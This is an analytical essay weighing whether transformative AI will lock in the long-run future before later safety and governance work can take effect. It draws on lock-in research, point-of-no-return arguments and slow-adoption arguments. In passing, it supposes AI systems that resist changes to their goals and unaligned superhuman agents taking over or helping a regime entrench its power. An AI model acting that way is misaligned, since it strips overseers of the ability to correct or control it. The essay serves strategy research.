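# Does transformative AI fix the long-run future when it arrives? Early lock-in as an objection to later safety work

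## What the objection claims

AI safety work tries to make advanced AI systems do what people intend, and AI governance work tries to bring the companies and governments that build them under workable rules. People who make the early lock-in objection expect much of the current work in both fields to come too late, because they think someone will use advanced AI to settle the long-run future soon after the technology appears. Their objection is about timing, so they may still think highly of the work itself.

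Suppose a foundation starts a programme this year to train auditors who will inspect AI companies, prepare a treaty between the leading AI powers, and support doctoral students in alignment, the study of how to give AI systems the goals their makers intend. The auditors qualify in three years. The treaty and the students' own research groups take about ten. Now suppose that AI capable of remaking the economy comes into use in year five. A critic would object that any work scheduled after that date may come too late. By year ten one government may dominate all the others. The negotiators would then have nobody to negotiate with, and the auditors could inspect only what that government allowed. The AI systems that run its army and police may already resist any change to their goals, so nobody could install a better alignment method in them.

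Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a change at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Ajeya Cotra, then a senior research analyst there, had used economic growth of 30 per cent a year as the threshold in her forecasts, but she called that threshold arbitrary in *AMA*, a question-and-answer thread on the Effective Altruism Forum (Cotra, 2021). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a more demanding idea, meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. Arrival is the period in which transformative AI first comes into use, which may last years. Post-arrival work is safety and governance work that people do after arrival, or do earlier but that takes effect only after arrival. Most of the work of the foundation's treaty team therefore falls under the objection, even though the team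 starts today.

### What "lock-in" means

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) call an important feature of the long-run future locked in at a given time if its outcome was notably uncertain before then and far fewer outcomes have any real probability afterwards. Human extinction is one of their examples. In another, independent groups send settlers into space in different directions, after which nobody can coordinate civilisation as a whole.

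Finnveden and colleagues mean the odds that an observer would give after watching millions of civilisations like this one, while still being unable to predict the weather or the genes of people not yet born. Lock-in happens when that observer's forecast narrows. If the odds were one person's guess, a historian would lock in democracy just by finding good reasons to expect it to last.

The main worry is a special case called global value lock-in. Powerful actors might end up with many different values before it happens, but afterwards they all hold values from a much smaller set, and it is very unlikely that any of them will adopt a value from outside that set. Lock-in need not be permanent, since Finnveden and colleagues include cases that last millions of years and then end, for instance when civilisation meets aliens.

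An older definition, from the philosopher Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), describes lock-in as the point at which key aspects of the future become "almost impossible to change". Finnveden and colleagues avoid this wording because it raises the question of who would be unable to make the change. Ord sorts existential catastrophes by what they lock in: a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or a civilisation stuck in a terrible form.

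The definitions give different results in two cases. In the first, a ruling council has complete power over loyal AI systems. It could restore free elections tomorrow, but its members will never want to. The future is locked in under the before-and-after test, because almost all the probability is now on the council's preferred world. Ord's wording, taken literally, does not cover this case, because the council could change everything with a vote. In the second case, competition always drives intelligent life to maximise its own reproduction, whatever anyone decides. This outcome fits Ord's wording because it is almost impossible to change. It does not count as lock-in under the before-and-after test, because no event ever narrowed the range of likely futures.

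The philosopher William MacAskill starts from a looser concept. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), he looks for effects that could easily have failed to occur, that last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's future, and that predictably change how valuable that future is. His example is a race between the United States and China to become the global hegemon, a single power with uncontested military and economic dominance. The winner's system of government might change beyond recognition over the centuries, but which country won could still affect how valuable the future is.

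Predictable path-dependence can occur with very little lock-in. Suppose the chance of a good long-run outcome is 60 per cent if one side wins the race and 40 per cent if the other does. The race then has a lasting and predictable effect on the value of the future, so it meets MacAskill's conditions. But good and bad outcomes both remain likely whoever wins, so the range of possible outcomes has hardly narrowed. Lock-in can also occur without predictable path-dependence, as with the scattered space settlers. Finnveden and colleagues count their departure as a lock-in event, but it fails MacAskill's third condition if nobody can tell whether a scattered civilisation is better or worse than a united one. The boundary between the two concepts is still not sharp. MacAskill considers the before-and-after definition the best he knows, and he regards lock-in as a large amount of predictable path-dependence.

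The objection requires lock-in, which is a stronger claim than a change in the odds. If a race has lowered the odds of a good outcome from 50 to 40 per cent, people who do safety work afterwards start from a worse position but can still improve it. Their work loses its point only when few outcomes remain possible. MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century. That could mean that events will rule out some outcomes and leave most open, or equally that there is a one-in-three chance that nearly all outcomes will be ruled out. These two readings have very different consequences for the foundation.

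A locked-in future also doesn't have to be a bad one. Finnveden and colleagues concede that their definition does not distinguish a rash decision to freeze one person's current opinions from a thoughtful society that has reflected for so long that it is unlikely to change its mind. The objection applies to both good and bad lock-in, because later safety workers would have little left to improve after the first and no way to change the second.

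### The argument in steps

Set out in full, the objection has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Arrival makes it possible for one actor to dominate everyone else, or for some group to build institutions that last indefinitely.
2. Someone uses that possibility soon, before most post-arrival work has taken effect.
3. What they fix includes the things that safety and governance work tries to influence: which goals AI systems pursue, who controls those systems, and who may correct them.
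4. Later work cannot undo it.
5. So post-arrival work will make little difference to the long-run future.

Defenders of the argument have different mechanisms in mind, and each mechanism supports different steps. One is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and power large enough for its holder to dominate everyone else. If a state or company gets one, dominance is possible, as the opening premise requires, and later work cannot undo the result because the dominant power can stop anyone who tries.

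Value lock-in mainly supports the claim about what becomes fixed. If a ruling group can store a set of goals in many copies of an AI system and use the copies to check one another for changes, then the goals that alignment researchers hoped to improve become permanent. The same technique supports the claim that permanent institutions are possible.

Institutions can become entrenched without a single winner. MacAskill suggests that two rival countries could bind themselves with a treaty enforced by AI systems, or that each could hold territory that no attacker can take. Later treaty negotiators would face an arrangement that neither side can change alone, which is a reason to think later work cannot undo the outcome even without a dominant power.

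This work gives much less support to the premise about timing. Finnveden and colleagues say plainly that *AGI and Lock-in* is mostly about what is feasible. They do not claim that highly stable institutions would be feasible as soon as AGI exists, since AI systems with the right stabilising properties might take longer to develop. They also think that less capable AI might be enough, so the ability to fix the future could come before AGI or well after it. And they describe a society that gradually makes itself more stable while reflecting for hundreds of years, with no sharp moment at which its values lock in. MacAskill does argue that those in power would want to secure their position quickly, at least for a while, because rapid AI progress would threaten them with new weapons and new ideologies. But securing power for ten years would not secure it for a million, and other people could still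 do safety work during those ten years.

The claim that later work cannot undo the outcome could mean that change is impossible or only that it will not happen, and definitions of lock-in differ on the same point. In the earlier example of the ruling council, outsiders cannot overthrow the council, but its members can change their minds. MacAskill allows that even a global dictator might give up power or reflect at length on what to do with it, though he thinks extensive reflection is less likely under a dictator, who would face no pressure to justify his views to anyone. Defenders of the premise therefore need to show both that nobody can force a change and that nobody can persuade the people who could make one.

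The conclusion needs all four premises, so moderate doubts about each add up quickly. Someone who gives each premise an 80 per cent chance, supposing that the earlier ones hold, should give all four together about a 41 per cent chance. They can therefore find every premise plausible and still think the argument more likely than not to fail somewhere. At 95 per cent each, the combined figure is 81 per cent.

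### Cotra's exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum

An exchange in Cotra's thread shows how people come to treat the conclusion as nearly certain. On 2 February 2021 Michael Aird, who posted as MichaelA, asked her whether work done before transformative AI could have predictable value afterwards, apart from its effect on the transition itself. For example, if transformative AI came in 2050 and the transition was basically over by 2060, could work on improving how institutions make decisions still do good after 2060? He suspected that many people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, assumed it could not. He argued that the definition of transformative AI does not justify that assumption. Some people who campaigned for democracy or against slavery before the Industrial Revolution had good effects on the world after it, and those effects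 were probably predictable at the time.

Cotra replied the same day, cautioning that she had not thought very deeply about the matter. She thought the possibility of lock-in was the best reason to expect any effect to last more than several hundred years. She imagined space probes that carry instructions for creating a valued form of digital life, with error correction to prevent drift. She added that many people may act as if they cannot influence anything after transformative AI because they believe this kind of technology will follow very soon afterwards, since AI would speed up the research needed to build it.

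In Cotra's answer, lock-in would allow anyone's influence to last, but if it comes early, it would also prevent later people from having that influence. She reported the belief in early lock-in as an explanation of how others behave and did not assign it a probability.

Aird replied on 3 February that her account basically matched his own views. He thought that as the idea spread, people turned "the most compelling reason" for lasting influence into the only reason, and a "substantial chance" that lock-in technology will follow closely into something "basically guaranteed". He thought they also overlooked lock-in events after the transition, which someone might influence by, for example, shaping political systems in lasting ways. He guessed that a few leading thinkers had worked through the question and that others had picked up a simplified version of their conclusion without noticing there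 was a question.

This is one forum user's impression, with no survey behind it. The error he describes is real however many people make it, and it concerns the premise about timing, where the published arguments are weakest. Aird did not reject the objection outright. He wanted more resources to go to lock-in events before or around the transition than to other ways of influencing what comes after, but he wanted those to get some resources too.

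### Two objections that resemble it

Other people would advise the foundation to drop its long-term projects because AI will do the work itself. *Which questions can't we punt*, an essay on research priorities in AI strategy, makes this argument about research. It argues that at some point, perhaps in about five years, AI will multiply humanity's capacity for strategic thinking a hundredfold, which could make today's marginal research on later problems far less valuable. It concludes that researchers should start by assuming they can postpone questions such as the alignment of superintelligent AI or the governance of space. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Cotra said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also intend to rely more and more on AI systems for their own safety work.

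Postponing a question until AI can help with it sounds like the same practical advice as the lock-in objection, but it depends on the opposite assumption, that there will still be time after AI arrives to use the answer. If the outcome is fixed first, postponing is the worst thing to do.

Expecting AI help also reduces the value of present work, but does not justify abandoning it. A reader commenting on *Which questions can't we punt* considered a 50 per cent chance that AI does over a hundred times as much work on a problem before anyone needs the answer, and a 50 per cent chance that it adds nothing appreciable. Work on the problem today then keeps about half its value, or a tenth if the chance of help is 90 per cent. The reader doubted that anyone could be that sure about many questions. A reply from the essay's side was that 90 per cent is not hard to reach if AI progress is explosive.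 Another commenter pointed out that coalition building and defences against biological threats may have built-in delays, so nobody can simply leave them until AI is ready to help. The foundation's treaty team cannot simply wait either, for much the same reason.

The other view easily mistaken for this objection is that all effects fade with time. On this view, the treaty and the auditors may do good for some decades, but chance and upheaval eventually erase their influence. MacAskill describes this as one of the most common objections to trying to improve the long-run future by any means other than preventing extinction. The prospect of AI can make the worry more vivid. *The future will be weirder than that*, a critique of strategy in animal advocacy, stresses that AGI would replace human labour and judgement in every domain, and a campaigner who accepts this may well wonder whether a law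 won today will mean anything afterwards.

The early lock-in objection requires that some effects last, and that they become fixed too soon for later safety work to change them. It therefore conflicts with the view that all effects fade. Evidence that AI could keep an institution stable for a million years counts against that view and in favour of the objection. MacAskill answers the fading view by arguing that AI could make some effects last, and anyone who adopts that reply has to ask how long the chance to shape those effects stays open.

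Someone could combine the two views and hold that the upheaval of arrival wipes out most of what people achieved before it, and that lock-in then preserves whatever results. Aird's question addressed roughly this belief, that earlier work counts only if it changes how the transition goes. Anyone who holds it has to defend both the erasure and the early lock-in.

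## The case that the outcome is settled by the time transformative AI arrives

Published work on lock-in mostly concerns whether it is feasible, so anyone who defends the objection still has to explain why the outcome would be settled so early. One explanation is that most people watch for the wrong date. In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) noted that a takeover usually means AI systems holding political control, ordering people about and monopolising violence. He argued that the date that matters for choosing what to work on is the point of no return, when the people trying to reduce AI risk lose most of their ability to do so. He thought it might come years before the milestones forecasters tend to use, such as the world economy doubling in four years or the deployment of superhuman AGI.

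Kokotajlo quotes Ord making much the same point about existential risk. The worst effects of climate change might come long after the last chance to prevent them, so Ord would focus on the time when people can still act.

### Three ways to be too late

Suppose a company has built a superhuman AI agent but keeps it confined because nobody knows how to align it. Other developers will soon have their own version, and there isn't enough time to convince them of the danger. When they deploy theirs, only the first company's agent could oppose it, and that agent is no safer. Kokotajlo thinks it is too late to change the outcome at this point, even if the AI then takes years to conquer the world.

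In this example, the company has too little time left both to find an alignment method and to persuade its rivals. It depends on both shortages. If someone found a cheap and reliable method in the remaining months, the company could give it to its competitors, who would have good reason to use it. The rivals also have to be close behind, or the company could keep its agent confined and continue the research.

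Kokotajlo's next example doesn't need a superhuman system. Companies build many weak and narrow AI systems into the economy, and the systems' capabilities improve much faster than alignment methods. The systems earn so much money that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow development or keep AI out of positions of power. People then wish they had done more research earlier, or started a political movement while the opposition was weaker. Engineers could still switch the systems off, but nobody with the authority to order a shutdown would want one.

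Political opposition can change, though, so calling it irreversible needs an argument. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, writes that worry about AI risk peaked in 2023–2024, that some of its loudest advocates provoked a backlash, and that by 2025–2026 the opportunities of AI were driving many political decisions. He calls this a pendulum. It may have been swinging back by August 2026, when someone writing about policy careers on the Effective Altruism Forum thought people were considering policies they would have laughed at four months earlier.

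This kind of loss would be permanent only if something stopped the pendulum. Economic dependence might do it, since every hospital, bank and army that comes to rely on AI makes it harder to slow down. The speed of AI progress might also do it, because a government could change its mind and still pass its law too late. In another essay, Amodei observes that AI models took only four years to go from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies, while legislation moves very slowly.

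In Kokotajlo's remaining example, AI is good at persuasion but not very capable at anything else. Powerful ideological factions have more money and data than the people worried about AI, so they have better persuasion tools. Politics becomes so tribal that nobody can get AI projects or governments to take the risk seriously. He adds that the people worried about AI might also stop functioning as a community, or become worse at seeking the truth. The damage is hard to repair because anyone trying to repair it would have to persuade the same people.

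It is unclear how good the tools would have to be to make governments incapable of dealing with AI. Polarisation and propaganda are old problems, and winning some more followers for conspiracy theories would not obviously be enough. A defender can answer that propaganda and censorship could do a lot of harm just by becoming steadily cheaper and more effective. But societies have recovered from periods of very bad public reasoning, including some under totalitarian governments. A decade of bad public reasoning, or one in which politicians refuse to slow AI down, is a point of no return only if something else irreversible, such as the deployment of an unaligned superhuman agent, happens before it ends.

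### Too late for whom, and to do what

In the comments on *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, a critic agreed that people have to act before an outcome occurs but objected to the post treating the point of no return as a fact about the world. The critic gave the example of a falling ball, where nobody can say when it becomes too late to catch the ball without knowing what tools are available. If the only tool is a net that breaks above a certain force, the deadline comes when the ball is falling too fast for that net. A stronger net would move the deadline later.

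The critic also thought that someone as pessimistic as Kokotajlo should place most of the loss in the past, some of it when OpenAI launched and some in 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener didn't drop everything to work on alignment. Kokotajlo replied that he had always meant the point of no return to be relative to a particular group, and that he measured the loss against the influence the group has now. On that definition, earlier losses don't count, and the point of no return comes when the group loses most of the influence it has left, however little that is.

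Another commenter took the critic's point to its extreme, arguing that somebody could in principle always type out the code for a safe AI, so a point of no return makes sense only for plans that people could realistically carry out. The commenter still found the concept useful, because people who expect to keep their influence until the AI attacks will make nonsensical plans.

The comparison with a falling ball fits the foundation's programme well, because the auditors, the treaty and the alignment research depend on different conditions, which could disappear in different years. For example, a persuasion disaster might end the treaty talks without stopping the alignment research, although the researchers would then struggle to get anyone to adopt their results.

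Kokotajlo's definition also makes the point of no return different from lock-in. If the people worried about AI risk fall out with one another and their organisations collapse, they may lose most of their influence in a year. The long-run future could be as uncertain afterwards as before, with governments, companies and voters still able to change it. The risk of such a loss is a good reason for the foundation to hurry, but it doesn't establish the objection's claim that later work by anybody else would be useless.

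### How ten years of power could become ten thousand

Anyone who thinks lock-in comes early has to explain how a short hold on power could become permanent. In his Forethought essay on persistent path-dependence, MacAskill answers with an idea he calls lock-in escape velocity. The leaders of a new world government might be able to make it very likely that they stay in power for 10 years. They could use that time to make a further 20 years very likely, then use those 20 years to secure another 40. Ten such stages, each twice as long as the last, would add up to 10,230 years. At each stage, the leaders would only need a method of ruling that lasts until they have found the next one.

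The scope of their control can grow too. A group might at first secure only its own position and start locking in particular laws later. Or the whole world might commit to a few minimal moral norms that gradually lead to much more extensive, unplanned lock-in. MacAskill concludes that the point of no return might come well before the technology for permanent institutions exists, and he thinks reaching escape velocity is probably already possible.

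The argument depends heavily on how the risk of losing power changes from one stage to the next. MacAskill gives no probabilities, so the ones used here are invented. The three assumptions compared here all give the regime a 10 per cent chance of falling during its first ten years, but they differ on the risk after that.

| Risk after the first ten years | Chance of surviving 10 stages (10,230 years) | Chance of surviving 17 stages (1.3 million years) | Chance of lasting for ever |
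|---|---|---|---|
| 10% in every decade | practically zero | practically zero | zero |
| 10% in every stage | 35% | 17% | zero |
| Halves at each stage: 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% and so on | 81% | 81% | 81% |

Each stage is twice as long as the one before, so a regime has to survive 1,023 decades to complete ten stages. If the risk stays at 10 per cent a decade, it has essentially no chance. A constant risk of 10 per cent a stage is far more favourable to the regime, because the risk per year then halves with each stage. The chance of survival still falls towards zero, but slowly enough that about one regime in six would last more than a million years.

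To have a real chance of lasting for ever, the regime must do better than that. The risks at all the stages must add up to a finite total. If the risk halves each time (10 per cent, 5 per cent, 2.5 per cent and so on), the total never exceeds 20 per cent, and the chance of survival levels off near 81 per cent. If the risk declines more slowly (10 per cent, 5 per cent, 3.3 per cent, 2.5 per cent and so on), the total grows without limit and the regime eventually falls. So escape velocity requires security to improve faster than threats accumulate, and a ruler who becomes only somewhat safer with each stage may not reach it.

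The regime that does reach it in this example still has about a 19 per cent chance of falling at some point, and more than three quarters of that chance comes in its first 30 years. People who want to change the outcome would therefore have most of their opportunity soon after the regime takes power. If it takes power when transformative AI arrives, that opportunity would come in years when, according to the objection, safety work achieves nothing.

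MacAskill uses historical examples to support the assumption that rulers will keep trying to entrench their values. Pope Innocent III launched a crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, which killed about 200,000 of them between 1209 and 1229. By 1350 Catharism had disappeared from Europe. Mary I of England had Protestants burned at the stake and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass, but a few years later Elizabeth I outlawed the Mass. Both cases are good evidence that people in power try to entrench their values, but only the first is evidence that they succeed. Mary's attempt failed when the ruler changed, and MacAskill thinks AI might one day make such changes unnecessary.

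MacAskill also suggests that the American founders may turn out to have reached escape velocity. They wrote liberal values into a constitution, and those values have survived in recognisable form for about 250 years. If the United States wins the race to superintelligence and builds AI-enforced institutions on the same values, the founders will have had a very lasting effect. This is an example of influence, but a poor example of a point of no return. Nobody in 1787 could have said that the long-run future was settled, and on MacAskill's own account the founders' success still depends on who wins a race this century.

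The same compounding could also keep the future open. MacAskill (2025), in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, uses "viatopia" for a society that is on track for a near-best outcome, whatever that turns out to be. He imagines the leading country pausing its most advanced AI development for one month. Its leaders might then extend the pause by another month, and later by several more. They might instead call a global convention and give it a month to write a constitution, and the convention could adopt a temporary one for a year while talks continued. A one-month pause is much easier to agree to than one lasting decades, and the leading country could perhaps pause alone without losing its lead. Each decision to extend would also draw on better information and better AI advice than anyone has today.

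A pause also has to last through each extension. If each extension has a 10 per cent chance of failing, the chance that ten in a row succeed is 35 per cent, the same as for the regime in the table's middle row. Extensions may also get harder, because each month that a country pauses alone gives its rivals more time to catch up, and a longer pause would then need their agreement. Still, the idea of escape velocity doesn't imply that the people using it will be trying to lock in the future.

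### Planning as though the next few years decide everything

The August 2026 post on policy careers applies this view to career planning. In an ordinary career, its writer says, someone does roughly the same amount of good each year for 30 years or more, so they can spend the early years collecting qualifications. That plan makes little sense if AI systems will soon do all the work of AI research. The writer thinks this is likely in around four years and gives it about a 10 per cent chance of being possible within one. A few short windows of opportunity might then account for most of what a person ever achieves. The next one to four years would be critical, and spending six years on a doctorate before doing anything useful would seem absurd.

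The post compares the coming period to March 2020, when the pandemic suddenly made years of preparation matter. Some of the people who had the most effect then had spent years writing pandemic plans. Others had no special preparation but were in the right place and reacted quickly. The writer therefore recommends doing slow preparatory work now, keeping the contacts and freedom needed to act fast in a crisis, and reconsidering the plan every few months.

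This advice would count against the foundation's doctoral students and leave its auditors, who qualify in three years, with a reasonable case. But it doesn't depend on the early lock-in objection, since someone could follow all of it and still expect safety work in year ten to matter a lot. The writer allows that after AI takes over AI research, people may agree to hold off on going further, may all be dead, or may still have a great deal to do. Part of the reason for concentrating on the next four years is that nobody can plan a career beyond that.

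Kokotajlo himself now promotes a plan to gain more time, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which his team at the AI Futures Project proposed. As Rodriguez and Cox describe it in their introduction to an interview with him for the 80,000 Hours podcast, the plan would replace the race to superintelligence with roughly a decade of slower, more transparent development, giving people time to solve alignment, spread the benefits of AI and avoid concentrating power in a few hands. Nobody knows whether governments will adopt it, and Kokotajlo had already changed his estimate of the odds when Lawfare interviewed him in August 2026, soon after the plan appeared. But if such a plan could delay the point of no return by ten years, the foundation's treaty and its alignment researchers might be ready in time.

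### Why arrival is the wrong cutoff

If the point of no return can come before transformative AI arrives, the objection applies to more work than its defenders usually intend. Suppose, as before, that AI remakes the economy in year five, but that the point of no return comes in year two. The auditors, who qualify in year three, are then too late, although the objection as usually stated doesn't apply to them because they start work two years before arrival. If the point of no return comes in year twelve instead, the treaty is in time when it takes effect in year ten, five years after arrival.

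Defenders could restate their objection so that it applies to work that takes effect after the point of no return, whenever that is. This would be more consistent but much harder to use. Arrival should at least be visible in economic statistics and in what AI systems can do, whereas a point of no return might pass unnoticed, and different kinds of work have different ones. Someone who wants to cancel the treaty programme would have to estimate when governments will lose the ability to make or enforce a treaty, and a forecast of when transformative AI arrives would not provide that estimate. Kokotajlo's examples show why the date might be earlier than arrival, but his definition equally allows a later one.

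Kokotajlo also concedes that there may be no single date. People might lose their influence gradually over several years, and he allows that the process may have begun years ago. In that case late work still has some value, but less than early work, and how much less depends on how fast influence declines. If influence halves every three years, a project that takes effect in year three has half the effect it would have today, and one that takes effect in year ten has about a tenth. If influence halves only every twenty years, the figures are 90 per cent and 71 per cent. Under either assumption, there is no sudden drop in year five. The treaty's negotiators may also understand AI far better in year ten than anyone does now, and so may get more out of whatever influence they still have.

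## The case that the outcome stays open after arrival

Kokotajlo's examples show how people could lose their influence early, but there are also good reasons to expect the outcome to stay open long after transformative AI arrives. The economy and government may absorb AI slowly enough for people to correct their mistakes. Several powers may survive the arrival and stop one another from settling anything. And events that settle a great deal may still leave most of the future's value undecided. Each of these could be true even if the others were false. For example, AI could advance suddenly in a world of evenly matched rivals, or spread slowly through a world that one country already dominates.

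### Slow adoption and the time it gives

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral candidate there, made the best-known argument for a gradual transition in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and they expect AI to transform society on the scale of the industrial revolution, but over decades. That would still meet Open Philanthropy's definition of transformative AI.

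In a keynote to a machine-learning conference in Seoul, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan divided AI's development and adoption into four stages. Researchers improve the models, companies turn the models into products, some people start using the products, and finally organisations, professions and laws change so that society can make full use of them. He calls this last stage adaptation and says it takes decades. He thinks it has not really started even in software engineering, where people took up AI unusually early.

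He compares it with the electrification of factories. A steam-powered factory had one huge engine that drove the machines through gears and belts. Owners first tried replacing the engine with an electric generator, and gained little. They gained much more when they moved power to wherever it was needed and rearranged the whole factory around the assembly line. This took 40 years, because owners also had to change how they trained, hired and dismissed workers, and governments had to write new labour laws.

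Some delays come from the outside world. Developing a medical treatment often requires clinical trials that involve thousands of people and take 10 to 15 years, and more computing can't replace them. Other delays come from AI systems being unreliable. Narayanan's team tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years, and found that accuracy had risen sharply while reliability had risen by only five or ten percentage points. An AI agent that is right 70 per cent of the time might succeed at the same 70 per cent of tasks every time, or it might fail unpredictably at any task. A hospital could use the predictable agent for the tasks it handles well, but would have little use for the other.

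If adaptation takes decades, the foundation's treaty would take effect near the start of that period, and its auditors could learn from the failures of many rounds of products and rules. Governments have corrected technology policy this way before. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a May 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute essay by Kapoor and Narayanan, describes how the US government once restricted exports of encryption software and proposed that every encrypted system have a back door for officials. Court rulings and executive action eventually removed the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and commerce. But the essay also includes a counterexample, in which terrorists' use of dynamite led to an expansion of FBI surveillance and the public accepted the increase in government power.

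Time also helps only if governments use it. Kapoor and Narayanan want them to invest in resilience, which is society's capacity to withstand and recover from attacks. They admit that this requires many agencies and legislators to work together, which the US federal government does badly. They had not yet seen concrete federal action even on measures that both sides of the AI debate support, such as transparency rules, audits and legal protection for safety researchers.

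Adoption figures give the gradual view some support. Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology* show that 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Those figures are old for this field. More recently, the writer Derek Thompson, who thinks Kapoor and Narayanan underestimate the dangers of AI, agreed with them about its slow effect on jobs. According to their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, he pointed out that economic growth was average, unemployment was below 5 per cent, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable.

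All of this evidence comes from systems that people had to fit into their own work, so it can't show how fast a system would spread if it could redesign the work itself. National averages would probably look ordinary even in the year before a sudden jump. They also wouldn't reveal a change inside a single laboratory or army, where a bid for dominance could well begin.

Narayanan says that his framework holds "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, makes the future unlike the past. He takes this possibility seriously but thinks people assume too much about what would follow. A company could claim recursive self-improvement when its model has only tried thousands of small changes to its own design and kept the ones that worked. The term could also mean that AI has replaced the creativity of the worldwide research community.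 He expects the milder kind first, because AI is much better at tasks whose results a computer can check, such as making a program faster. He also argues that neither kind would automatically produce humanlike AI, a transformed economy or superintelligence.

This is a good reason to doubt that a laboratory breakthrough would remake the economy overnight, but a company or state could gain a lead in weapons or surveillance without remaking the economy. *AI 2027*, a scenario Kokotajlo co-wrote, describes such a path. The commentary *Lab vs. Life* points out that the company in that scenario builds superintelligence in relative isolation, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expect each advance to depend on what people learn from using the last one.

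Defenders of early lock-in can reply with a point that Kapoor and Narayanan concede: an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI before using it to do harm. A government or AI company that wanted to seize power could use its own systems to try while hospitals and law firms were still deciding whether to buy them.

Narayanan's optimism also depends on later governance work. He thinks a future in which AI systems own and run companies would be dystopian whether or not the systems are aligned, and he expects that preventing it will take hard political work. If he is right about the pace, most of that work will happen during the decades of adaptation, so the argument for a gradual transition is partly an argument for programmes like the foundation's.

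### Why several powers might keep the future open

Even if AI advanced very quickly, it might leave power divided. Suppose that after transformative AI arrives, three blocs of countries have comparable armies and AI systems. One makes most of the advanced chips, another has most of the cheap energy, and the third is the largest market. None of them can impose a permanent settlement on the others. Each has to keep revising its laws and strategy, or its rivals will overtake it. Any agreement lasts only as long as each side wants to keep it, and a bloc that grows stronger can ask for better terms. Each bloc also has something the others need, so it can press them to change their policies, including their rules on AI. The foundation's negotiators would therefore still have blocs to negotiate with ten and thirty years after arrival.

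Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, also thought competition was the source of change most likely to last, although he argued in his blog series *The Most Important Century* that advanced AI could lead to civilisations that stay stable for billions of years. In a follow-up, *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021), he listed reasons no ruler has yet kept a society fixed. Rulers die, and new generations replace old ones. No government can monitor everything. Droughts and shortages upset its plans, and elected governments usually want to improve things rather than preserve them. He thought technology could weaken all of these obstacles. But a government with total control at home could still be attacked from abroad, and he saw no particular reason why better technology would change that.

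On his blog, *Overcoming Bias*, the economist Robin Hanson criticised Karnofsky on this point. As Karnofsky summarises it, Hanson's critique was that competition between societies would continue and keep the world changing. It also implied that populations would grow until nearly everyone had to work almost constantly to survive.

Karnofsky argued that continued competition would make the long-run future fairly predictable. Individual governments might rise and fall for ever while the most ambitious, productive and aggressive digital beings came to fill most of the galaxy. He therefore distinguished three kinds of future. In the first, governments lock in whatever they choose. In the second, competition continues but its results are easy to predict. In the third, which he called true dynamism, important events remain unpredictable, perhaps because people have deliberately kept them that way.

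Safety workers in a competitive world could still affect which country leads in a given century. But if competition always rewards the same traits, they might have little effect on the kind of beings that exist a million years later. A defender of the multipolar argument who wants to show that post-arrival work can change the long-run future therefore needs something closer to true dynamism, or at least competition slow enough for people to agree on limits to it.

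Hanson returned to the subject in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a response to MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. He thought MacAskill had mixed up two ways values might stop changing, and he had different doubts about each. An immortal power with stable values might take over the world and forbid any departure from them. Or, with nobody in charge, competition might gradually make the fittest values the most common.

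Hanson argued that a takeover needs much more than immortality. People long thought bacteria were immortal, yet bacteria compete fiercely, so it is easy to imagine a world full of immortal beings with nobody in charge. Immortality doesn't guarantee stable values either. Firms, clubs, cities and nations can outlive all their members, but their values often change a great deal. Software doesn't die, but it decays, and people keep altering it. The only route to a takeover in the book that seemed sufficient to him was a single AI system rapidly becoming more capable than all of humanity, and he was sceptical of that. He added that even a power that ruled Earth's civilisation for ages would have to compete with aliens in roughly a billion years.

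These are good arguments against treating immortality as sufficient, but they are weaker against the method that Finnveden and colleagues propose. Cities and firms change partly because new people join them and bring new aims. AI systems that compared themselves with stored copies of the original would have a defence against value drift that cities lack. Hanson says there are many good reasons to doubt that AI might have specially protected values, but he doesn't give them in this reply. Even if a regime ended after a billion years, that would make little difference to people hoping to do useful safety work in the decades after arrival.

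Hanson's other doubt affects the foundation more directly. MacAskill had proposed a long period of reflection before humanity does anything irreversible, along with measures such as international rules to stop any one country from becoming too populous. He acknowledged a "lock-in paradox", in which people have to lock in some institutions to prevent a worse and more thorough lock-in. Hanson replied that any central power strong enough to do this could itself lock in everyone's values. He guessed that values would converge much faster under such a power than under competition.

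If he is right, the foundation's treaty could bring about the outcome it was meant to prevent. A treaty that only requires inspections leaves its members free to change course, but one that creates an agency able to overrule any government, with no expiry date on its powers, gives somebody the means to dominate everyone else. So the treaty's design would matter a great deal, and negotiators in year ten might be the last people able to get it right.

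Karnofsky listed his case for lock-in among the weakest points in his series and called his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". He had no in-depth technical report to rely on, only informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel, and he said he was far from confident in his own thinking. Riedel later developed those ideas at length with Finnveden and Shulman in *AGI and Lock-in*, so Karnofsky's concessions from 2021 are not evidence against the fuller argument. They do show that a prominent writer was relying on the idea before anyone had worked it out in detail, which fits Aird's suspicion that people picked up a simplified conclusion.

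Karnofsky also thought that even without lock-in, this might still be the most important century, because it would be humanity's last chance to shape the change from a world run by humans to one run by something very different. Billions of years of unpredictable developments would follow. Early AI safety work could therefore be unusually valuable even if later work never became useless. Many people who find the objection persuasive may hold only this weaker belief, which gives them a reason to start early but no reason to cancel the treaty.

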